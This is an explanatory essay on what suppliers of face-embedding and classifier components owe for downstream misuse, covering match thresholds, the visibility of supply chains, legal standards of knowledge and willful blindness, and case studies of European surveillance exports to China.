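# What Suppliers of AI Classifiers and Embeddings Owe for How Their Components Are Used

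## Classifiers, embeddings and what their suppliers can see

Many AI systems contain parts that don't generate text, images or speech. A face-matching model measures how alike two faces are. An emotion classifier attaches a label such as "angry" to a face or a voice, and an embedding model turns documents or photographs into lists of numbers so that software can find similar ones. Companies sell or publish these parts, and other firms build them into finished products such as phone locks, border gates, hiring tools and police search systems. Some of those products are used for repression, unlawful surveillance or discrimination. Export controls, product rules, contracts and lawsuits differ on whether the company that made the part shares the blame, and the answer depends largely on what the company knew or could have found out.

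A component supplier sells, licenses or publishes a classifier or embedding. An integrator builds that component into a finished system, and a deployer, such as a police force or an employer, uses the system. Downstream misuse is harmful or unlawful use of the finished system by an integrator, a deployer or a later buyer.

### Scores, vectors and thresholds

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category or gives it a score. An emotion classifier with three categories, for example, passes the pixels of a face through layers of arithmetic and produces one raw number per category, say 2 for "angry", 1 for "neutral" and 0 for "happy". A standard last step, the softmax, raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum, so that the scores add up to 1. In this example, the scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

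Somebody then has to pick a threshold. With a score of 0.67, this face triggers an alert if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.8. The score reflects how closely the face resembles training pictures that people had labelled "angry", which is weak evidence of what the person feels. *City Sentinel* (Shabir, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) describes a city surveillance system with several such parts. Its fire detector raises an alert whenever the score passes a preset threshold, and its violence classifier, correct on 82.1% of test frames, highlights stretches of video for an operator to review.

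An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input so that similar inputs lie close together. A text model places a question near passages that answer it, and an image model places two photographs of the same building near each other. To embed a face, software first finds it in the image, straightens it and crops it. A network then converts the crop into a vector, which in the widely used ArcFace design has 512 numbers. Training moves the vectors for pictures of the same person closer together and those for different people further apart. The individual numbers don't correspond to features such as the nose or jaw, and a vector is informative only when compared with other vectors.

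The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products; the bottom line multiplies their lengths. S is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose face vectors had three numbers instead of 512, and two photographs gave x = (1, 2, 2) and y = (2, −1, 2). The top line is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4. Each vector has length √9 = 3, so S = 4/9, or about 0.44. Some systems use squared distance instead. *ScoreShield* (2026), a paper on protecting similarity scores, points out that squared distance equals 2 − 2S for vectors of length 1, so the two measures rank pairs identically.

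Two systems that use ArcFace embeddings set very different thresholds for a match. In City Sentinel, Shabir and colleagues set the threshold at 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a design for finding missing people at mass gatherings, sets it at 0.72. A score of 0.44 is therefore a match in the first system but not in the second. The two may run differently trained networks, so their scores are only roughly comparable. But in both cases the builders of the finished system chose the threshold, and the supplier of the network had no part in it.

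### One face model, many uses

A phone lock compares the face in front of the camera with one stored embedding, and a passport gate compares a traveller with the photograph in the document. Both are verification, which checks one score against one threshold. A crowd search is identification, in which software compares a face with every embedding in a gallery and ranks the results (*Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, 2026). The network computes embeddings the same way for both tasks. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face recognition benchmark, tested a single ArcFace model on both. The model's scores for pairs showing the same person fell sharply on images with covered faces, low resolution or profile poses, which are common in footage of crowds.

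A phone lock differs from a watchlist in its database, threshold and user. The size of the database alone changes what an error rate means. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation models, cites a requirement from NIST, the US standards institute, and FIDO, an industry alliance for secure login, that face verification accept at most 0.01% of pairs that show different people. The best current models meet that limit while wrongly rejecting fewer than 1% of genuine pairs. At that limit, about one stranger in 10,000 could unlock a phone. British police can search roughly 19 million custody images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on their system. If the same error rate applied, a single search would return about 1,900 wrong matches. The police system, however, uses its own threshold, and trained staff review the results.

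The threshold also affects who bears the errors. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the police system, which uses an algorithm from Cognitec, and found that wrong matches were more likely for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of this in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. They reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of fewer investigative leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that gave a potential match from 56% to 14%, according to police documents that DESIblitz, a British Asian news site, cites from the Guardian's reporting. Police bodies changed the pattern of discrimination by changing the threshold, while the algorithm stayed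 the same.

Sometimes one deployer covers the whole range of uses. StopWatch, a group that campaigns on policing, notes that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police both use NeoFace, a product of the Japanese firm NEC, for live scanning of crowds, searches with images of past events and checks that an officer initiates. The missing-persons system could also go from a welcome use to an alarming one if photographs of protest organisers replaced its gallery, with no change to the matching code.

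### From supplier to integrator to deployer

In the British case the chain is short. Cognitec supplied the algorithm, the Home Office procured it for the Police National Database, and police forces run about 25,000 searches a month. Other chains are longer. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) mentions exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's face recognition for sale to universities. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that reads printed characters and feeds a text extractor. The extractor feeds a model that predicts the quality of job candidates, and that model ends up in a hiring product. The maker of the character reader may never have considered employment discrimination.

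How much a supplier learns about the later links depends heavily on how it delivers the component.

| Mode of supply | What the supplier can see afterwards | Can it cut off use? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted interface: the model stays on the supplier's servers and customers send it inputs | Accounts, bills, volume and timing of requests; technically also inputs and outputs | Yes, by closing the account or the service |
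| Licensed software kit: customers install it on their own machines | The contract, support requests and any usage data the kit sends back | In part: it can withhold updates and support, or let a time-limited licence key lapse |
| Downloadable weights: the trained numbers of the model, under terms of use and sometimes behind a registration form | Download counts, and names if it requires registration | Only for future downloads; existing copies keep working |
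| Open publication: code and weights that anyone may copy and repost | Public traces, such as citations or code that names the model | No |

Suppliers can see the most about how their components are used when they host them as a service. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, observed that providers already log requests to bill for them. The paper lists patterns that could indicate surveillance of a population: a high rate of face requests, many faces in one image, and a steady flow of different faces. Repeated searches for one person across many images could indicate tracking. These patterns only justify a closer look, since face recognition at a stadium's ticket gates might produce much the same traffic.

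A supplier with the technical means to inspect how customers use its services may still learn of misuse from outsiders, partly because it has promised confidentiality. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft had said in May that an earlier review found no breach of its terms. After the article it looked again and found evidence that supported parts of the report, as its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). It then disabled specified storage and AI services. Throughout, the company read only its own business records and, for privacy reasons, never opened the customer's content. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of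 its privacy commitments to customers.

Suppliers see even less when their software runs on customers' own servers. Microsoft (2025) said in its May statement that it has no visibility into how customers use its software there. Suppliers also do not control which version customers keep using, so a supplier may have a fix for a discriminatory result but be unable to install it. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported that British police were still running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current. Cognitec said that upgrades since 5.5 had significantly reduced bias.

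Once a supplier releases a model's weights, terms of use are almost the only control it has left over how the model is used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, licences with acceptable-use policies have been displacing fully open ones by share of downloads. But these terms are hard to enforce. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) finds no viable methods for tracing where a released model has gone, and little infrastructure for detecting breaches even when someone can trace it.

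City Sentinel shows how little a supplier may be able to see. Its builders, at a Pakistani institute, combined openly available face and object models on a workstation with a mid-range graphics card. In a small trial, operators took an average of 47 seconds to add a new person to the database and 12 seconds to find a flagged person in the live feed. None of this required contact with the models' developers, who could learn of it from the published paper like anyone else.

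### The accountability horizon

A firm generally knows the parties it deals with directly, and perhaps the parties those deal with, but beyond one or two steps it may know nothing. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the firm's "accountability horizon". The supplier does not know the setting in which people will use the system, and the deployer does not know how the supplier trained and tested the model. A sound risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no single actor can make one. They doubt that laws built on risk management suit such supply chains.

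More information would help to some extent. One proposal is for suppliers to run "know your customer" checks, like those banks carry out, and to monitor for misuse, though monitoring reaches only a step or two along the supply chain. Some risks cannot be detected before the sale. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk can arise from how several firms' technologies interact, and then appears only once the system is in use. It attributes part of suppliers' ignorance to commercial confidentiality, and proposes allocating responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

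Suppliers are also partly responsible for how little they can see. Cobbe and colleagues found that providers of hosted AI typically made few if any checks on who their customers were or what they intended, while their contracts disclaimed liability and reserved the right to withdraw the service at will. A provider that could have asked its customers what they intended, and insisted on an answer, has less excuse for not knowing than a developer whose weights were copied by a stranger.

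Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. The most downloaded was a classifier that detects explicit images. They also compared 320,065 pairs of models in which one was derived from the other. The licence changed in about 15% of pairs, mostly to looser terms. The derived model's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's, which leaves less room for warnings about unsuitable uses. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that about 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of adaptation away from the original. Two rounds is already about the limit of what the first supplier could expect to see.

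*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed popular models one stage further, into some 136,000 public software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, the project dropped restrictive licence clauses. Licences written for AI models, which often forbid particular uses, survived in 0.4% of cases. The study tracked licence clauses rather than how the software was used, and a project can drop a clause against surveillance without surveilling anyone. It also covered only public code, so a police contractor's private system would not appear. Still, a supplier cannot count on its conditions reaching the people who might break them.

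*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the widest map so far, and it traces business relationships between organisations. The researchers started from 36 large model providers, searched the web month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract relationships from over 13,000 documents. After filtering, they had 4,520 actors and 37,472 ties. When they checked 50 extracted relationships by hand, 45 were right in every field, four had sources they could not check, and one had a wrong status. Among companies, the top tenth account for about 80% of the ties. Government bodies, including the US military, are at the downstream end of the network.

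In the map, 80.1% of the ties appear in only one document, so a component supplier that searched the public record for its customers' customers would often have a single press release to go on. Private deals would not appear in that record at all. The map's coverage is also thinnest in face recognition, the area most important to this subject. None of the 36 starting points is a face recognition specialist, and neither Cognitec nor NEC is among them.

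A supplier may therefore not know how its component is used because the facts are beyond its reach, because its contracts keep them from view, or because it prefers not to know. Javadi and colleagues identified an incentive for such deliberate ignorance in the European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, which shielded hosts of unlawful content as long as they had no actual knowledge of it. A provider unsure of its position might choose to "play dumb" rather than monitor. Suppliers benefit from that choice if their responsibility for another's use depends only on what they knew, but a duty to make reasonable checks must specify how far beyond what they can already see they have to look.

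## Telling the knowledge standards apart

Suppose a supplier licenses a kit that turns photographs of faces into embeddings. The integrator that licenses it builds search systems and may sell one to a police unit known for ethnic profiling. If the unit then uses the system to pick out members of a minority, the supplier may be liable under any of four separate legal standards, based respectively on what it wanted, what it believed, what it deliberately avoided finding out, and what a careful firm would have discovered.

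Section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), a template for American legislatures writing criminal law, gives the most exact definitions of several of these standards. Judges in civil cases use the same terms but don't always give them the same meanings.

### Seven standards

The table lists the standards from hardest to easiest for an accuser to prove. A red flag is a circumstance of a transaction that suggests an improper use, user or destination.

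| Standard | What the accuser must prove | Whose judgement counts | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The supplier's conscious aim was to bring about the misuse | The supplier's own | Marketing aimed at the misuse; features built for it |
| Actual knowledge | The supplier was aware of the fact or, for a future result, aware that it was practically certain | The supplier's own | Internal messages; testimony that someone read a report |
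| Willful blindness | The supplier believed the fact highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it | The supplier's own | Orders not to ask; facts it kept from its lawyers |
| Recklessness | The supplier consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The supplier's own as to awareness; a law-abiding person's as to how bad the lapse was | Warnings that staff discussed and set aside |
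| Reason to know | The supplier had information from which a reasonable person would infer the fact | A reasonable person's, given that information | Documents in its files; red flags in the order |
| Failure of reasonable diligence | The supplier skipped checks that a careful supplier would have made | A reasonable person's | Industry practice; public reports that a search would have found |
| Liability without fault | The supplier did the act that the law covers, or its product caused the harm | Nobody's | Sales and technical records |

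Purpose depends on what the supplier is trying to bring about, so the likelihood of that use hardly matters. A supplier that licenses the kit to help the police unit profile people acts purposely even if it expects the unit to buy from someone else. If the supplier wants only the licence fee, it does not act purposely, however sure it is that the unit will profile people.

Actual knowledge requires awareness, and a person can receive a document without being aware of its contents. In Intel v. Sulyma (2020), a pension case, Intel argued that a former employee had sued too late because it had given him disclosures about its retirement plans long before. He had looked at some of them, but testified that he did not know his accounts held hedge funds and private equity. The Supreme Court held unanimously that people do not necessarily have actual knowledge of disclosures that they receive but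 do not read, or cannot recall reading. SCOTUSblog's *Justices unanimously side with retirement-plan participant in plain reading of "actual knowledge"* points out that the Court left lawyers free to use circumstantial evidence of knowledge, such as electronic records of how someone engaged with a document, and to argue willful blindness.

Recklessness and negligence both involve a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A reckless person is aware of the risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person is unaware of it but should have been aware. The *Model Penal Code* requires a gross departure from normal standards of conduct for both, whereas a lack of reasonable care is enough in most civil suits. Where a criminal statute names no mental state, the Code makes recklessness the minimum. Other statutes use the term "reckless" differently. Under the False Claims Act, which penalises false bills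 to the US government, the D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, treats "reckless disregard" as an aggravated form of gross negligence.

Reason to know and reasonable diligence differ in whether the supplier already had the information. If the integrator's order mentions a police tender, the supplier has reason to know who the customer is. A newspaper report that nobody at the supplier read bears only on diligence. Statutes do not always keep the standards separate. Carlson and Huneke point out in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)* that US export rules treat "reason to know" as a variant of knowledge, which they define to include awareness of a high probability, while the Iran Sanctions Act counts a person who "should have known" as acting knowingly. Anyone who applies a statute therefore has to check how it defines these terms.

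Patent law can impose liability without fault. A firm that makes or sells a patented invention without permission infringes the patent even if it doesn't know the patent exists. The *Model Penal Code* confines criminal liability without fault to minor offences ("violations") and to offences under other statutes whose drafters plainly intended it.

Under the Code, proof of a more blameworthy state of mind also satisfies a less blameworthy one, so a law against acting knowingly also covers a supplier that acts purposely. The standards lower in the table do not always follow this order. A supplier that consciously takes a 20% risk of supplying an abusive police unit may be reckless, even though no reasonable person would infer from a 20% chance that the component was going to that unit.

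### The copied deep fryer

The leading US test for willful blindness comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, had a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. In 1997 Sunbeam, an American competitor, asked a Hong Kong manufacturer called Pentalpha to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not tell the lawyer that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed the patent and wrote a letter clearing the design. Sunbeam sold the copies in the United States for less than SEB charged, and SEB sued Sunbeam and later Pentalpha.

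SEB claimed that Pentalpha had induced other companies to infringe SEB's patent. The Supreme Court held that liability for inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent. It drew this rule from an older one about component suppliers, under which the seller of a part made especially for a patented combination is liable only if it knows that the combination is patented and infringing. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it about the lawsuit.

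The Supreme Court held that a defendant is willfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. It rejected the lower court's test, which required only that Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk, because a known risk can fall well short of a high probability and a person can be indifferent to a risk without trying to stay ignorant of it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the Court had never before held that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and the holding may extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

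Pentalpha lost under the stricter test as well. It had researched the market and chosen to copy almost all of SEB's design. Its chief executive, John Sham, was named as an inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for sale abroad usually carry no US patent markings, so the lack of markings on the fryer from Hong Kong gave him no reason to think it was unpatented. The Court found his silence towards the lawyer even more telling, and could see no motive for it except to create a claim of plausible deniability. A component supplier would be in much the same position if it commissioned a human rights review of an integrator and withheld the police tender from the reviewers.

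### Knowledge or a substitute for it

Pentalpha's case raises the question of whether someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact knows it or is only treated as if he did. The same question had divided the judges in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). Jewell drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. A stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered him $100 to take it across. A federal agent testified that Jewell thought there was probably something illegal in the car, and that he checked the glove box, the trunk and under the front seat without finding anything. Jewell said at trial that he had noticed a void in the trunk, which he did not investigate. The judge told the jurors that they could convict him even if he was not actually aware of the drugs, as long as his ignorance came entirely from a conscious purpose to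 avoid the truth.

The Ninth Circuit upheld Jewell's conviction on two grounds that are hard to reconcile. The first was that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, which matters only if the two differ. The second was that people commonly "know" facts of which they are less than certain, so acting knowingly includes acting with awareness of a high probability, and on that reading Jewell did know. Under section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists likewise establishes knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist.

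Judge Anthony Kennedy dissented. He accepted the Code's clause as a definition of knowledge but objected to an instruction that let jurors convict a man they found to be ignorant. In 2011, by then a Supreme Court justice, he was the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*. He again argued that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute by analogy. He also questioned whether the two are always equally blameworthy, since a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying in the witness box may be less guilty than one who knowingly arranges the perjury. Kennedy thought Pentalpha's conduct might well have proved actual knowledge, because the law often counts a well-founded but uncertain belief as knowledge.

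Alex Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, agrees that willful ignorance is not knowledge, and argues that the Code's clause leaves out some willfully ignorant people and includes some who are only reckless. A traveller who sees a 30% or 40% chance that a suitcase contains drugs, and deliberately does not look, is willfully ignorant, but the clause does not cover him because the probability is not high. Another traveller sees a 60% chance, has no feasible way to check and makes no effort to stay ignorant. He is only reckless, yet the clause would count him as knowing.

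Sarch still thinks that courts may sometimes punish the willfully ignorant as if they knew, provided they are as culpable as someone who knowingly did the same thing in the same circumstances. His example is a car company's chief executive who suspects that managers are faking emissions tests, turns down an internal investigation and orders his advisers never to raise the matter again. Anyone who acts despite such a suspicion is at least reckless. According to *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant* (2020), a review of the book, recklessness becomes as culpable as knowledge when the person also culpably fails in a duty to make reasonable inquiries.

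For a component supplier, this dispute determines whether avoiding information matters. If awareness of a high probability is knowledge, a supplier that thinks the police sale very likely cannot defend itself by showing that it never avoided information. If willful blindness is instead a substitute for knowledge, the accuser must also prove that the supplier deliberately avoided learning the truth.

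### Willful blindness and negligence

Critics of the doctrine also fear that jurors will consider what a sensible person would have checked instead of what the defendant believed. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, whom the majority in *Jewell* quoted, supported the doctrine but called it unstable for this reason. He wanted to confine it to people who realise that a fact is probable and refrain from confirming it so that they can deny knowledge later. Anything wider, he wrote, would be indistinguishable from negligence. Kennedy's dissent in the same case describes a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico. Even if the child decides to carry it home without learning what is inside, the dissent says, he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs.

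The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, the jury instruction that federal judges in the western United States now use, answers part of this worry. Jurors must find that the defendant was aware of a high probability that the fact was true and deliberately avoided confirming it. They may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed the opposite, or was merely negligent, careless or foolish. But prosecutors do not have to prove, as Williams would have required, that the defendant wanted to be able to deny knowledge. Some other federal appeals courts do require that motive, Sarch reports. The difference could decide the case of a supplier that does not inspect its customers' data because it has promised them confidentiality. Where motive is required, that reason would fully rebut a claim of deliberate ignorance. In the Ninth Circuit, the judge may, but need not, tell jurors to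 consider an innocent reason.

*Global-Tech* itself lends the critics some support. As written, the Supreme Court's two-part test requires much more than negligence, but the jury that found Pentalpha liable never applied it. By Kennedy's account, the trial judge had instructed jurors on the much looser standard "knew or should have known". The Court let the verdict stand because jurors could easily have found willful blindness on the evidence.

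The argument from equal blame also tends to widen the doctrine. In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, Sarch argues that courts that accept this argument are committed to letting some egregious reckless ignorance substitute for knowledge too. But he doubts that negligence could ever be blameworthy enough to do so.

### What a company knows

Courts usually attribute to a company whatever an employee learns in the course of the job. That rule is little help when the relevant facts are split among employees who haven't talked to each other. At the supplier of the face-embedding kit, for example, a salesperson might know that the integrator is bidding for a police contract. An engineer might know that the integrator asked how well the kit works on faces from one ethnic group, and a policy analyst might have read about the unit's record.

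The First Circuit was willing to add such pieces together in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). The law required banks to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told jurors that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies split knowledge among their staff.

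The crime was a willful failure to report, so besides pooled knowledge, jurors had to find that an employee had acted willfully or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. A former teller testified that a head teller had once deliberately not filed a report because the man was a good customer. Staff had speculated that he was a bookmaker and suspected that he was arranging his withdrawals to avoid the reports. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted the two head tellers of aiding the offence.

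The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of pooling employees' knowledge in a civil case against Science Applications International Corporation. The company advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material while also working for firms with a stake in the subject, and had certified that it had no conflicts of interest. The court rejected a jury instruction that allowed jurors to add up what all the employees knew. Under that instruction, the jury could have found the company liable even if no one there knew about both sets of contracts and the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The False Claims Act can still apply to companies that split knowledge up, because a company structure that prevented it from learning the truth may be evidence of deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard.

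Under the Boston ruling, the supplier with the three uninformed colleagues would therefore count as knowing who its customer was. Under the Washington ruling it would not, unless the accuser showed that the supplier had kept its sales, engineering and policy staff apart deliberately or with gross carelessness. Sarch proposes a rule between the two, which would attribute the missing knowledge to the company when some employees culpably keep information from others. It would cover a sales director who tells staff not to forward complaints to the legal department, but not an ordinary failure to communicate.

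### The face-embedding kit under each standard

Suppose one manager at the supplier makes the whole decision, so pooling is not an issue. The integrator has already agreed to sell its system to the police unit. The manager does not know this, has no wish to help the police, and wants the licence fee. Nobody asks the integrator who its customers are, although a careful supplier would have asked and the answer would have revealed the deal. In four versions of the case, the manager puts the chance that the integrator is selling to the unit at 20%, 55%, 80% and 95%. Each estimate is reasonable given what the supplier has been told in that version.

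In one version of the story, no warning arrives. In the second, a human rights group sends an email whose subject line mentions a police contract for the kit. The manager sees the subject line but doesn't open the email, to avoid learning more. The estimate already takes the subject line into account. In the table, "With email" means that the supplier meets the standard only in the second version.

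| Standard | 20% | 55% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No | No | No | No |
| Actual knowledge | No | No | No | Arguable |
| High-probability clause of the *Model Penal Code* | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Willful blindness | No | Arguable, with email | With email | With email |
| Recklessness | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reason to know | With email | Arguable; yes with email | Yes | Yes |
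| Failure of reasonable diligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liability without fault, where a law imposes it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The unopened email doesn't help prove actual knowledge, if courts read the term as they did in the Intel case. It matters mainly for willful blindness. Choosing not to open it could count as the deliberate action *Global-Tech* requires, since the most damaging evidence against Pentalpha was also something its chief executive chose not to do, though a defence lawyer would object that not opening an email is hardly an action. The manager's reason for not opening it matters more than this objection. If the email had gone to a spam folder, or the manager had meant to read it and forgotten, the ignorance would be careless rather than willful. Under the reason-to-know standard, it is irrelevant why the manager didn't open the email, provided that a reasonable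 person would have seen and opened it.

Some entries are arguable because neither the Code nor the Supreme Court sets a percentage at which a probability becomes high. Sarch uses 60% as an example of a high probability, so 55% is borderline. Under his own looser account of willful ignorance, the manager who puts the probability at 55% and avoids the email would clearly qualify. At 20%, recklessness depends on how grave the harm is and how easily the supplier could have checked. Ethnic profiling by police is grave, and the supplier could have checked by asking one question, so the accuser has a fair case.

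Which fact the accuser has to prove can change which column the supplier falls in. Suppose the manager sees an 80% chance of the sale and, if it goes through, a 70% chance that the unit will use the system for profiling. The chance of profiling is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The manager is well past a high probability about the customer, but 56% may not be enough for the misuse, so accusers do better under a law that requires knowledge of the customer only. It also matters whether the fact already exists. In the *Model Penal Code*, the high-probability clause is meant for existing facts, and future results of a person's conduct require practical certainty. The definition in the US export rules that Carlson and Huneke quote has no such limit and extends to a high probability of "future occurrence".

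All of this assumes that the supplier's manager reads the signs correctly. A complacent manager might honestly put the chance at 5% when the evidence would lead most people to put it at 80%. That supplier has no actual knowledge, is not willfully blind and is probably not reckless, but it still had reason to know. Another supplier might ask the integrator for its customer list, check it against public tenders and still be deceived by a convincing lie. It has met every standard of care in the table, and only a rule of liability without fault would make it pay.

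## Judging what a component can be turned to: lessons from surveillance

In the face-embedding kit example, the manager already had an estimate of how likely the police sale was. Real suppliers have to make that estimate themselves before they sign. Amnesty International's *Out of Control* (2020), an investigation of European surveillance exports to China, judged sales by four factors: the type of product, the buyer's use for it, the buyer, and the country. Suppliers in the documented cases usually knew the buyer and the country but knew much less about the use.

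### Classifiers that look for one ethnic group

An ethnicity classifier takes an image of a face, or its embedding, and scores how likely the person is to belong to a given group. Amnesty International cites an investigation by IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, which found 12 government projects across China that required software to recognise Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority. Amnesty also cites estimates that the authorities had detained up to a million Uyghurs and members of other minorities in camps in north-western Xinjiang.

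A company that bid for one of these projects could read in the tender how the system would be used. The finished system was practically certain to pick people out by ethnicity, which is enough for actual knowledge. Purpose is harder to prove because a bidder may want only the contract, but building a feature for the project is good evidence of purpose.

Ethnicity classifiers have some ordinary uses. An auditor might use one to check whether a face-matching model makes more errors for some groups than others. But that requires labels for several groups and a fixed set of test images, whereas a detector for a single minority that runs on street cameras has no obvious benign purpose. The position of a supplier of a general face embedding is less clear, because an integrator with enough labelled photographs can train a small ethnicity classifier on the supplier's vectors, and the supplier may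 never find out.

In October 2019, the US Commerce Department cited repression in Xinjiang when it added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties. The 28 included the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii objected publicly. The department added CloudWalk, another face recognition company, in 2020. The department did not need proof that each company had sold an ethnicity classifier, but from then on, anyone who supplied these companies with components had a government's public accusation to consider.

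### Three European suppliers in China

The Dutch company Noldus sells FaceReader, an emotion classifier for laboratory research, and The Observer XT, software for recording and analysing behaviour. It confirmed to Amnesty International that it had sold FaceReader directly to China's Ministry of Public Security, and both products to the ministry's police university in 2017. A police academy obtained The Observer XT through an intermediary in 2018 for a "digital prison" teaching laboratory. In Xinjiang, a university belonging to a paramilitary organisation bought The Observer XT in 2012, and another university bought both products in late 2018.

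At the time, FaceReader could also recognise a returning research subject and estimate a person's ethnicity, gender and age. Noldus said these functions helped refine the emotion scores. It argued its products were not surveillance technology, because customers used them in studies with ethical approval and the consent of all participants. But the ministry had told Noldus it was studying deception by high-ranking people suspected of corruption. Suspects cannot easily refuse to take part in a police study, so a careful supplier would have asked how the ministry obtained their consent. Amnesty received no clear answer about what checks Noldus had made.

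Amnesty accepted that the products were unsuitable for mass surveillance, and it did not investigate whether the university projects contributed to state control in Xinjiang. On this evidence, Noldus knew who its buyers were and probably fell short of reasonable diligence, but nothing shows that it knew of any abuse or avoided learning of one. The sale in late 2018 is the hardest to defend, because the mainstream press was by then reporting frequently on abuses in Xinjiang. Noldus removed face and ethnicity recognition from FaceReader in July 2019, the same month that the Dutch news outlet De Correspondent reported on the sale to the ministry. The company later adopted a policy on sales to police and defence agencies. Dutch customs officials concluded in June 2020 that Noldus had exported nothing covered by export rules.

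Morpho, a French company that is now part of Idemia, won a tender in 2015 to supply face recognition equipment to Shanghai's police, the Public Security Bureau. Idemia told Amnesty that the system searched recorded footage after offences such as burglary and did not scan live video. Idemia gave no evidence that anyone had assessed the human rights risks. After the 2017 merger that created Idemia, the company stopped selling identification systems to Chinese authorities, partly because it was concerned about how the authorities might use them.

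How far Morpho was at fault depends on what counts as misuse. Amnesty wants to ban all face recognition for identification, including police searches of recorded footage, and by that standard Morpho knew all the relevant facts. If the misuse is ethnic profiling or the pursuit of dissidents, the tender shows only that Morpho knew who its customer was. The strongest charge is then that Morpho failed to do due diligence, and that charge can rest only on what it could have learned before the sale. Some of Amnesty's evidence about Chinese police surveillance appeared later, including a 2018 report in a state newspaper that face recognition was an essential part of Skynet, the national camera network.

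The Swedish company Axis supplied cameras, which have many ordinary uses, but its own website described helping police in the city of Guilin with a Skynet project that was to grow from 8,000 to 30,000 cameras within a year. Other Axis cameras reached Chinese police through local resellers. Axis first told Amnesty that it had no information that its products would be used for large-scale surveillance. When Amnesty pointed to the website, Axis replied that its customers had not indicated any uses that might violate human rights.

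The first reply is hard to reconcile with the Guilin story, which is good evidence that Axis actually knew the scale of the surveillance. The second reply could be true, so the case against Axis on abuse is that it had reason to know or lacked diligence. Amnesty found that Axis relied heavily on what customers told it and could not show any other way of investigating the effects of its sales. Since 2018 Axis has automatically screened its partners and the end users it knows of, which it says covers most larger projects.

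### Amazon's restriction on Rekognition

Amazon's Rekognition is a hosted image-analysis service that can compare faces. In a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union, it matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mug shots, though Amazon disputed the findings. In June 2020, days after IBM said it would stop selling face recognition, Amazon said it would bar police from using Rekognition for a year, which it hoped would give Congress time to pass rules, according to Fortune (2020).

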